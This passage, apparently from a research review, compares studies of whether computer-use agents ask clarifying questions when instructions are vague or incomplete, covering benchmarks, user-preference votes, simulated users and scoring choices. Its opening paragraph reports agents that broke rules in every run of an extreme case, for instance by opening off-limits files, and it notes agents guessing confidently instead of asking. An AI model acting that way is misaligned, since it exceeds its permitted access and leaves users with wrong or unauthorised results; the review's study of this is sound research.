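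In the last row, the extreme case, the agents finished the work in 77.5% of runs but broke a rule every time, for instance by opening off-limits files. Judging from the estimated gain, they asked in only about 4% of runs. The request gave no sign that a rule existed, so nothing prompted them to ask, much as the menu may not prompt an agent to ask about ice. The zero also partly reflects the test's design, as in *AmbiBench*, because the scoring program enforces unstated rules.

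Vague goals did less damage than missing goals at first, but more once the estimated answers were included. An agent with no goal can see that it must ask, while one with a vague goal often finds a plausible reading and carries on. Pu and colleagues similarly found that replacing a detail with words such as "the file", instead of deleting it, often led agents to make confident but wrong assumptions. The instruction "click Delete" carries the same risk because it sounds complete and every Delete link on the page seems to satisfy it.

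The agent program mattered too, as it did for Codex-5.1-mini in UnderSpecBench. Averaged over the models, agents asked in 26.6% of the underspecified runs in NullClaw and in 8.5–10.7% in the other three programs. Huang and colleagues found that request rates differed more between programs than between models.

### What real users preferred

Benchmark builders decide which details to remove from tasks, whereas *Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) let people bring their own. Two anonymous agents did each task on identical virtual computers, and the person chose the better agent. After filtering, the study had 2,201 votes from 1,058 users and covered 12 agents.

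People's task descriptions averaged about 17 words and often left out details such as a file's location. The agents could call the user, but those that worked only through the screen typically guessed instead. Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's Operator were better at asking. Agents that called the user once or twice won more often than those that never called or called many times.

This is the only study here in which people judged screen agents' questions on tasks of their own, but it doesn't show that the questions caused the wins. Claude Sonnet 4 led the overall ranking, so agents that ask well may win because they are better in general. An agent may also ask many questions because it is already struggling. Wang and colleagues found that correct results influenced votes most. A fairer test would run the same agent on the same requests with and without its question action.

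The setting probably also made questions seem less disruptive. Most of the users were paid participants there to evaluate agents, so an interruption disrupted them less than it would someone who had handed over a task to do something else.

### Answers from a simulated user

Simulated users supplied the answers in *AmbiBench* and in Pu and colleagues' tests, and real people may be less helpful.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 simulated users with 451 people on τ-bench, where an agent talks to a user while operating software tools. The simulated users were too cooperative and showed too little frustration and ambiguity. Agents succeeded more often with them than with people. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) adds that simulated users ask more questions and are more polite than real ones.

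Some of the evidence is positive. In *SWE-Together* (2026), four annotators tried to identify the real user in pairs of coding sessions, one with a real user and one with a simulated user. They chose the simulated user 46% of the time, which is close to chance.

But a simulated user can sound natural and still give the wrong answer. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) reports that measures of overall resemblance to real users can miss a simulated user who pursues the wrong goal or ignores a constraint. For example, if the simulated user answers "question" when the task requires "bug", the agent deletes the wrong label, but an annotator might notice nothing odd.

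Of these problems, excessive cooperation affects the measured gains most directly and would inflate them. If real users gave useful answers only 80% of the time, as Pathak and Krishna assumed for their robot, Claude Opus 4.5's 31-point gain on the tool tasks would shrink to roughly 25 points, before counting any harm from wrong answers.

### Why the gains can't be ranked

Even with perfect users, the measured gain from clarification depends on how a study counts success. Pu and colleagues count a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeds, whereas Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues require all three to succeed.

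| Agent without a question | At least one success in three | Success in all three | Gain from asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks a link at random each time | 70% | 4% | 30 or 96 points |
| Always clicks the top link | 33% | 33% | 67 points |

For an agent that guesses at random, asking the same question raises the score by 30 points if any success in three attempts counts, and by 96 points if all three must succeed. Real users get one attempt, which succeeds 33% of the time for both agents. Compared with that single-attempt rate, the first measure understates the value of asking whenever guesses vary, and the second overstates it.

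The studies also give agents information at different times. Agents get the clarified OSWorld instructions at the start and the feedback after a failure, but they get most of the other answers only if they ask. GPT-5 gained 12.2 points on OSWorld and GPT-5.2 gained 32 on the tool tasks, but this doesn't show that questions work better than clear instructions, because the models, tasks, missing details and scoring also differ.

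The findings can be compared only within each study, but several agree. Agents that can ask for clarification often don't, and even when they can ask, most fail some tasks that they can do with complete instructions. In both studies that varied or counted questions, asking more helped only up to a point. None of these experiments measures the benefit of asking which of several matching controls to click.
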